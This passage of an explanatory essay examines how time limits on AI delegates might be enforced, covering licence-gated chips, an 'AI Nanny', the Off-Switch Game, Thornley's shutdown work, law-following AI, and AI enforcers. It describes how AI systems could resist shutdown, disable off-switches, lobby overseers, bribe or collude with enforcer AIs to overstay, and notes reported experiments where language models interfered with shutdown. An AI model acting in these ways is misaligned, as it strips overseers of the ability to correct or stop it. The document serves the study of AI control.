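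The lender can also approve a refused action afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. This helps when someone has forgotten to extend a permission. Rost fears that a very capable system would gain power by acting in a crisis and getting approval later. But with Racioppi's proxy, the action would not have happened yet, so the people asked to approve it could still say no.

### Chips that stop without a licence

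An AI whose keys have expired can still run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes to make running depend on permission as well. Manufacturers would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block would do a simple job that the chip can't work without, and would have an allowance that starts at zero. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, who returns a digitally signed licence that works only for that number. Each computation uses up some of the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its job and the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a per cent of an Nvidia H100.

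Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. With licences, the enforcer can turn off the chip by not renewing them. Charles I could not get hold of the Massachusetts charter because it was in Boston, but if the colony had needed a fresh licence from London every week, he would only have had to stop sending them.

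Someone still has to withhold the licence. Petrie leaves open who would do this, but suggests national regulators or the members of a treaty. One of his calculations assumes a million chips, each with a thousand blocks, and two licences a day for each block, or two billion licences a day in total. Officials could not issue that many by hand, so a program would have to, and it would keep issuing them after 31 December unless someone had set it to stop. Enforcement would then depend on an official revoking the licences, as it would if there were no end date. For the licences to lapse automatically, a legislature would have to put the date into the issuing program too, so that they ran out unless legislators voted to continue.

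Some designs share the decision to renew an AI's term among several governments. If all of them must approve each renewal, any one of them can end the term by doing nothing, and can threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. If a majority is enough, no single government has this power, but the AI's supporters have fewer governments to win over. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates shared control as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it isn't clear what should happen when a government fails to reply. He thinks the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, because many states would not accept others being able to turn off their computers.

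A chip licence is also an imprecise way to end one AI's authority, because the block counts computations without identifying the program that performs them. To stop a single delegate, an authoriser would have to know which chips it was using, and would stop everything else on them as well. Expiring permissions are more precise but leave the AI running, so a government would probably want both.

The scheme also has to cover nearly every chip that could run the AI, because existing chips have no security blocks and would keep running without a licence. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. On that estimate, the whole process would take five and a half to eight years. In the earlier examples, a delegate whose capacity doubled every four months overcame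 even a ten-thousandfold disadvantage in less than five years.

Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for controlling AI through hardware. The table gives his ratings for some that could help to end an AI's operation.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider closes the account | In use now | The customer can move to another country or use its own computers |
| Inspectors visit data centres | Usable now | They can't watch continuously |
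| Chips prove where they are | Near-term, for a version that relies on software | Versions that resist tampering well need more research |
| Chips stop without a licence | Needs research and development | New chips take years to design and to replace old ones |
| Several governments must approve a training run | Speculative | No prototype exists |

Governments could realistically require security blocks because few factories make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023). Ansari thinks this opportunity is shrinking, while the mechanisms that would use it are years away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that researchers can't wait for a problem to appear before they start work, because changes to chips take a long time to reach the market. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an international off switch, but they list as an open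 question how far AI could spread before such a switch became infeasible.

Ansari thinks chips should meet the standard nuclear inspectors use, which requires that tampering leave evidence, not that it be impossible. But evidence helps only if someone is able and willing to respond to it, so this standard assumes that an enforcer still exists.

Rost requires that people be able to use an override without needing abilities they lack. Withholding a licence meets this requirement about as well as anything could, because refusing takes no skill. But it doesn't address dependence, since an official whose hospitals and tax office run on the licensed chips will probably renew the licence.

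### A nanny with a 200-year term

An AI that had taken over the chip factories would need some other reason to stop. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagines an AI of roughly that strength, about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a vast number of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out how to create a much more intelligent AI safely. Its designers would give it a fixed set of goals, including handing over power to a smarter AI within 200 years.

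Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. But the AI Nanny would hand control to another AI rather than back to the people it has looked after, and nobody outside it enforces the handover. Probably nobody could, because another of its goals is to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, and a machine strong enough to remove it in year 201 would be such a technology. The same goal makes the handover awkward, because the Nanny has to stop people from building a more intelligent AI for most of two centuries and then, at a time it chooses itself, let them finish one and give it control of the world.

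Goertzel argues that the Nanny would keep to its goals instead of making itself a dictator. He says that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to start wanting different ones. The Nanny would also have a strong inhibition against anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. He admits that nobody can specify such goals perfectly. As a partial answer, he would give the Nanny another goal, to stay open-minded about whether it has misunderstood the others, but he concedes that it could misunderstand that one too.

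He calls the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary. In a later academic article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also allows for a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever. A designer could evidently leave the end date out of the plan.

According to the Alignment Forum's short encyclopaedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a "Friendly AI", then the usual name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for people. They deny that the Nanny would be significantly easier to build than a Friendly AI, as Goertzel's case requires.

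He is right that the Nanny's goals don't have to survive repeated redesigns, because it isn't allowed to make itself much more intelligent. That avoids one hard problem, but most of the others remain. Its designers would have to specify what counts as ceding control, so that it couldn't hand over power in name while keeping the robots, and how it should judge what most people would oppose. An end date among the AI's goals is only as reliable as its other goals, and a mistake in this one might stay hidden for 200 years, by which time nobody could correct it.

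### Goals that run out

A more modest idea is to give an AI goals that stop mattering to it on a set date. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of safety proposals, lists "motivational weaknesses" among the most promising approaches for the medium term. These make an AI easier to control without improving its values. For example, an AI might care far more about the near future than the distant future.

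Suppose an AI runs a country's power grid until 31 December 2036. Its designers score it on how cheaply it keeps the power on until midnight that day. Nothing that happens later affects the score, so on 1 January the AI has no reason to resist the engineers who come to turn it off.

It also has no reason to leave things in good order. In November it could cut costs by signing a thirty-year contract with a gas supplier that discounts long commitments, because it doesn't count losses after December. It could borrow money and leave the next operator to repay it. It might write a hundred smaller programs to manage substations and give none of them an end date, because adding one takes effort and doesn't help it meet its goals. If those programs have goals that extend beyond December, the country will be left with a hundred AIs that have no end date.

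The AI can do all this without caring about power after its term. Burdett's will could tie up her house only through trustees, whom a judge could overrule. The grid AI would also leave contracts behind, and a court could refuse to recognise any that ran beyond its term. But its programs could keep working without trustees. Racioppi's rule on delegation would help here, because any permissions the AI passed on to those programs would expire when its own did.

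Designers could instead score the AI on the condition of the grid for some years after it leaves. This would give it a reason to avoid bad contracts, but also a reason to stay in charge, since staying would be one way to improve the grid's condition in those years.

None of this helps officials who want to remove the AI early. If they tried in June 2034, the AI would still have a reason to protect the remaining two and a half years of its score.

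### When a machine does better to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is about an AI that people may want to stop at any time. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Acting at once amounts to disabling the switch. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

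Suppose it thinks that continuing is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, it can expect

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and the human knows whether continuing would be good, she lets it continue in the good case and stops it in the bad one. It can then expect

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, so nobody has to force it to. It benefits because the human knows things that it doesn't.

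But if the human chooses wrongly with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. That is 5 at a 10 per cent error rate but only 2 at 40 per cent, which is no better than acting without her. Now suppose her error rate stays at 10 per cent while the robot learns more and becomes surer that continuing is good.

| Robot's confidence that continuing is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
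|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 |

If the robot's confidence is *p*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better only if the human's chance of being wrong, *e*, is less than the robot's, 1 − *p*. The AI loses its reason to defer as its judgement overtakes its overseers', which is when people would most want the limit to hold.

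*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational. If she is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants, and it might disable the switch even then. Because *p* in the calculation above is the robot's own estimate, a robot that is certain would disable its switch just as readily if it were wrong.

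The game supports a renewal vote better than a fixed date. If legislators vote in 2036 to remove the grid AI, they may have noticed a problem that the AI missed, so it has a reason to respect the vote. A date they chose ten years earlier is very weak evidence of whether the AI should still be running in 2037. An AI that accepted correction only because people might know better could therefore conclude that leaving on that date would help nobody.

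The argument also assumes that the AI wants what is best for its principal. An AI with other goals gains nothing from a human's better knowledge of what is good for humans.

### An AI with no preference about when it stops

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has looked for an AI that would stop without first judging whether people know better. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he asks for an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. He proves three theorems about why this is hard. Given some innocent-looking assumptions about rational choice, an AI that cares whether anyone presses the button will try to influence the press, even if it has to give something up to do so. An AI that distinguishes finely enough between outcomes to be useful will usually care. The more patient the AI is, the more it will give up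 to influence the press.

The grid AI illustrates why an AI would usually care when it is shut down. Suppose it is exactly indifferent between stopping in June and running until December, and then a new turbine makes the December plan slightly better. If the AI ranks every pair of outcomes, it must now prefer December, which gives it a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. To keep it indifferent, its designers would have to rebalance its rewards whenever a change made one date better than the other.

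The more patient an AI is, the more it might sacrifice to keep running. Suppose each future year of operation is worth 10 to the AI when it arrives. If the AI now values each year half as much as the one before, all its future years together are worth 10 to it, so it would sacrifice at most 10 to keep them. If it values each year nine-tenths as much as the one before, they are worth 90. But people would want a patient AI to plan a power grid.

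Thornley's remedy is to drop the assumption that the AI can rank every pair of outcomes. He would train it to have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would prefer a good June plan to a bad one, and likewise for December plans, but it would have no preference between any June plan and any December plan. This differs from indifference because slightly improving the December plan would not make the AI prefer it to the June plan.

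The AI still has to choose when it doesn't know how long it will run. Suppose that if it works normally it will score 5 by June or 10 by December, and is equally likely to stop in either month. It could instead spend 1 on lobbying its overseers, which would raise the chance of running until December to 90 per cent. An AI that maximised its expected score would lobby:

- Working normally: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5
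- Lobbying: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5

Thornley's AI would compare June outcomes only with other June outcomes, and December outcomes only with other December outcomes. Lobbying would get it 4 instead of 5 in June and 9 instead of 10 in December, so it doesn't lobby. Such an AI would suit a fixed term well because, unlike Biddle, it would never spend anything on winning a renewal.

Some decision theorists object that someone could lead an agent with gaps in its preferences through a series of trades that leave it worse off. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. A more practical worry is whether anyone can build such an AI. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave roughly this way in small simulated grids, by reducing an agent's reward if it keeps choosing to run for the same length of time. These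 agents are far simpler than a system that runs a country's electricity. The AI might also create successors without its unusual preferences, if those successors would improve its results no matter when it stopped.

In published experiments, some recent language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, occasionally even when instructed to allow it. Others have complied almost every time.

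### An AI that obeys the law

Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose a different disposition in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when their principals order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal enough to commit crimes for whoever controls them, and especially about agents that work for governments. They argue that the law can impose duties on AI agents without giving them any rights.

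If a statute ended its authority on 31 December, a law-following delegate would stop that day, whether or not it thought stopping was wise. It would also refuse to help a president who stayed on after his term ended. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments that automate their armies and offices will lose the check provided by people who can refuse to cooperate. A law-following delegate would restore part of that check.

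But somebody has to decide what the law requires. An AI that obeyed the law but wanted to stay could look for an arguably legal way to do so, as many presidents have done, and it might be better at legal argument than the judges. Its designers could require it to accept the ruling of a human court. That would rule out most of the bad arguments, but the AI could still legally campaign for a renewal and stay if it got one.

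### Why a stronger system might accept correction

All these dispositions would have to last after the AI became strong enough to do as it liked. Rost considers three routes to accepting correction. The robot in the Off-Switch Game, Thornley's AI and law-following AI all take the first, in which the system itself is disposed to accept correction. Petrie's chips are an architectural constraint, and no one has shown that such a constraint would hold at every level of ability. A legislature could also keep its delegate too weak to resist, but that would mean never letting the AI outgrow the institutions that set its time limit.

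Rost may be too quick to equate a willingness to stop with alignment in general. Making an AI willing to stop is a narrower aim than giving it the whole of human values. Thornley's AI could have badly mistaken goals about electricity and still stop on time. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection also applies less strongly to Thornley's AI than to Goertzel's Nanny, because nobody would have to teach Thornley's AI how to look after the world for two centuries. But a willingness to stop may still be too hard to instill reliably, and an AI with mistaken goals could do a great deal of damage before its term ended.

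Rost thinks people need a technical guarantee that they can shut a system down, as well as the legal power to do so. He takes this requirement from AI safety research and thinks human institutions have no real equivalent. The closest he finds is the Roman dictatorship, but the social pressures that made dictators resign would all weaken together against a system that its overseers could not understand.

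A system might also accept correction to keep people's trust, though Rost isn't sure that this differs from having the right values. Such a system would need that trust much as a Mexican president needed his party. If it found a way to govern without that trust, it would lose this reason to accept correction.

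## Could other AI systems enforce the limit?

If people became too weak to remove an AI delegate, several other AI systems of similar strength might do it for them. Suppose one AI runs a country's power grid for a term that ends on 31 December 2036, and three others run the railways, the water supply and the banks. If the grid AI is still giving orders on 1 January, any two of the three can stop it by cutting off its fuel, cooling water or money, but one acting alone would fail.

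AI systems enforcing the limit would face the same coordination problem as the farmers and townspeople. Together, they must be strong enough to beat the grid AI. Their interests must differ enough that it can't satisfy them all with one bargain. They must also agree on when its term ends and have a reason to enforce a date that humans chose.

Keeping the AIs comparably powerful is harder than agreeing on a fixed date. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a study of how long AI-run institutions could last, points out that a loyal AI may not understand what a much more capable one is doing. An institution that relied on AI guards might therefore have to keep them as capable as any other AI, possibly by banning anything better. If engineers upgraded the grid AI in 2035 and left the other three alone, the scheme could fail before anyone tested it.

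### Would strong AIs keep a law that protects humans?

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson suggested why strong AIs might act on rules that protect humans. He thought shared law mattered more than making robots weak and short-lived, as his students wanted, or giving them the right values, as experts at a workshop wanted. Someone forced to emigrate would look for a country where she could earn a living without fear of robbery, rather than compare how each country's people answer surveys about their values. Once robots were vastly more capable than people, humans would be more like retirees choosing where to live. They would have few skills to sell, so they would mostly need neighbours who respected their property. The robots would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and if the same law covered humans, humans could live comfortably on their savings whatever the robots valued.

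Hanson's argument about peace and property also applies to end dates. The bank AI needs loans to fall due on the dates in their contracts. If it lets the grid AI ignore a date in a statute, other systems may start to consider which dates they can ignore. Guive Assadi defends a similar view in *The case for AI property rights*. He argues that secure property is a focal point, so AIs that took property from humans would endanger their own holdings, even if human labour had become worthless.

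One objection is that AIs could enforce such a law among themselves without extending its protection to humans. American courts enforced white people's contracts and property rights for generations while treating enslaved Black people as property. Slaveholders did not think this endangered their own property rights, because everyone knew whom the exception covered. The line between AIs and humans would be at least as clear. A commenter on Hanson's post *Retiring Humans* made much the same objection.

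*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also questions whether there would be several comparable AIs. One might overpower its rivals after a breakthrough. Several might build a single successor that combined their goals, or merge to avoid wasteful competition. Any of these would leave no comparable AI to enforce the grid AI's end date.

AIs may have little need for law among themselves. The abstract of a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, ties the value of law to human failings. People can process only so much information, favour their friends, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these failings have less reason to value the rule of law.

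Hanson gives his fullest answer in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers. He recommends strongly enforcing contracts for retirement and inheritance, so that they become deeply embedded in legal practice. Later generations would then hesitate to break them, for fear that other contracts would break down too. This partly answers the comparison with slavery, because American law excluded enslaved people from its protection, whereas AIs that robbed humans would be breaking the kind of contracts they already used themselves. In episode 48 of the AXRP podcast (2026), the host described a future in which AIs had worked alongside humans for decades, and so joined the human property system before they took over all the work. Assadi agreed that this was roughly what he had in mind.

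Hanson concedes that the approach might not work in every scenario. The economist Bryan Caplan challenged him on this in a 2016 Econlib exchange about Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which imagines emulated human minds running on computers so fast that they would experience thousands of years in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation of these minds had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance in one human year would be about 40 per cent. That implies roughly 100 generations, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is 0.39. Hanson replied that he was offering "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two.

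Caplan's figure assumes that the risk stays the same each generation. If contracts became more entrenched with time, as Hanson expects, the risk would fall. If it started at 0.5 per cent and shrank by a twentieth each generation, the total risk would stay below 10 per cent however long the arrangement lasted. So they disagree partly about whether custom grows stronger or weaker over time, and neither has evidence about how AIs would treat custom.

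Even if Hanson is right, his argument supports restraint better than enforcement. An AI can respect a pensioner's savings by leaving them alone, but to remove the grid AI, the bank AI has to start a conflict on behalf of people who can't make it do so.

### Who watches the enforcers?

People would also need a way to make sure that the rail, water and bank AIs did their job. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traces this problem to the Roman satirist Juvenal, who said it was no use putting wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. If someone guards the guards, someone else must guard *them*, and so on, but the supply of guards is finite. Even if each guard watches several others, they may run out of capacity.

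In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Rost recounts that the political scientist Robert Dahl thought rule by guardians demands more knowledge and virtue than any group of people has shown. A very capable AI might have enough knowledge, but that would not make it trustworthy.

Hurwicz thought the regress could end in several ways. The simplest is a device that needs no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves a car park by the wrong exit. Expiring chip licences are an attempt at something similar for AI.

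He put more weight on *intervenors*, his term for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to discourage it in others. Well-functioning societies try to choose such people as judges. An AI enforcer built along the lines of *Law-Following AI* would be an artificial intervenor if its designers succeeded. But they would have to make three systems reliably lawful, and if they could do that, they could probably have made the grid AI leave on its own.

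Voters can end the regress too. If corrupt police answer to corrupt elected supervisors, citizens can vote the supervisors out. But this works only if elections are free and supervisors who lose them also lose their power. People who had become too weak to remove the grid AI might not be able to remove the bank AI either.

Self-interest may be enough to get the limit enforced, even without honest guardians. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting and prosecuted the corrupt members. The officials were not elected, but the case advanced their careers and protected them from blame. A legislature could promise part of the grid AI's work to whichever AI removed the grid AI, much as Edward I let a lord keep land that his tenant had illegally given to an abbey. If the AI running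 the banks did this, it would also run part of the grid and be harder to remove at the end of its own term.

Hurwicz also imagines three guards watching each other in a circle. The first watches a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. This arrangement needs no fourth guard, but it works only if being watched makes a guard behave honestly.

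### Collusion

Hurwicz denied that an equilibrium (a stable outcome, like either one in the farmers' example) enforces itself. The usual analysis covers only legal moves and assumes the players can't collude. He wanted designers to analyse the "true game", which also includes illegal moves. Enforcement succeeds, roughly, when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones.

Using the figures from the farmers and townspeople, each enforcer loses 3 if the grid AI overstays and 1 if it acts to prevent that. Two of the three enforcers must act. If the rail AI expects exactly one of the others to act, it does better to join in, because it then loses 1 instead of 3. If it expects both to act, it can do nothing and lose nothing. All three might therefore wait for someone else. The legislature can fix this by naming in advance the two that must act and keeping the third in reserve.

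But the grid AI can also bribe two of the three enforcers with free electricity worth 2.5 each, just as the ruler could buy off the townspeople. The third can't remove it alone. The bribes total 5, so the grid AI gains by offering them whenever staying is worth more than that.

A legislature could make bribery more expensive by letting any one enforcer remove the grid AI, which would then have to bribe all three at a total cost of 7.5. However, one faulty enforcer could then end the grid AI's term too soon. If each enforcer independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the term is over, the chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent. Requiring two to agree would lower the chance of a mistaken removal to 2.8 per cent.

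The AIs could also make a bargain without bribes. Suppose the rail, water and bank AIs have end dates of their own, in 2038, 2040 and 2042. Even if they compete for money and electricity, all four might want to stay past their end dates, and then they would all gain from an agreement never to remove one another.

Such a pact would have a commitment problem. The bank AI might help remove the other three, after which nobody would be left to remove it. But Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties who disagree could overcome such problems by jointly designing AI systems to enforce their compromise. They are writing about humans, but four AI delegates could use the same method to enforce a pact against their end dates. A legislature could reward whichever AI exposed the pact, but the most attractive reward might be a longer term, which would weaken the time limit.

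### Shared flaws

The enforcers could also fail without colluding. They might be versions of the same model or trained on much the same data, so one bad argument that the term hadn't ended might persuade all three. If they all depend on records kept by the grid AI, they could also fail together in the way Rost feared.

Suppose each enforcer has a 10 per cent chance of failing to act. The table shows the chance that the grid AI stays in place if removing it takes a majority of the enforcers. In the last column, half of each enforcer's chance of failure comes from a flaw they all share, and the other half is independent.

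| Number of enforcers | All failures independent | Half of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

If AI enforcers fail independently, adding more of them soon makes the scheme very reliable. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes them all fail, the risk can't fall below 5 per cent however many there are. Identical copies that received the same information might be no better than one. A government could reduce the shared risk by buying from different developers, but it can't easily measure how much remains, because systems that agree in every test may all be right or all have the same fault.

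### An enforcer that never dies

Designers could weaken the motive for a pact by giving the enforcers no end dates. They could also train the enforcers to be completely loyal to the instructions of whoever set up the scheme, so that no bribe would tempt them. But these changes would bring back dead-hand control, this time with enforcers that no court could overrule.

Finnveden and colleagues describe how this might work, assuming an AI that can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as any person. An institution staffed by such AIs could store its founders' aims as a complete artificial mind instead of a written document. When something unforeseen happened, it would start a fresh copy of that mind, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. Copies in many places would protect the mind against fires and earthquakes. Other AIs would supervise the ones doing the daily work, test their loyalty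 and regularly reset them to an earlier state, in case experience had changed their goals.

If most of the world's economic and military powers set up and armed such an institution, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, though they don't argue that this is likely. They consider their arguments about storing information and resisting attack solid, but are less sure that AIs could be made and kept loyal.

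Burdett's control of her house ended because her trustees had to obey Vice-Chancellor Bacon. This institution would need no trustees, tenants or clerks outside its own staff of AIs, so people could not stop it by refusing to cooperate. That matters more than its staff not ageing. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Dictators also lose power when their soldiers turn on them, as Compaoré's did, but AI soldiers loyal to the founders would not turn on them.

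The institution might have to restrict what living people could do. To keep its aims from changing, it could avoid philosophical questions that might change them, or in the extreme case halt technological progress so that it never faced a situation its founders hadn't considered. A judge can decide that a founder's instructions no longer make sense, as a New York court did with Pulitzer's newspaper, whereas a copy of the founder's mind would decide whether the founder would have agreed.

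The same methods could preserve a time limit, because the institution would stop if its instructions required it to. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to make an institution resistant to every kind of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic voting. Such an enforcer could remove AI delegates when their terms end and leave everything else to living voters. Its founders would still have to define who may vote, what counts as a fair election and when a term has ended. Even though English judges could correct one another, they took more than five centuries to get from the first entails to a settled rule against perpetuities.

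Hanson's contracts raise a milder version of this problem. He wants to let older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. If the law protected those contracts strongly enough to restrain AIs, it would also protect whatever conditions the dead attached to their money.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that founders could first make an institution stable for a few decades, then use that time to extend its life to a few hundred years. An AI enforcer with a thirty-year term could likewise become permanent without anyone choosing that at the start, unless another enforcer could remove it when the term ended.
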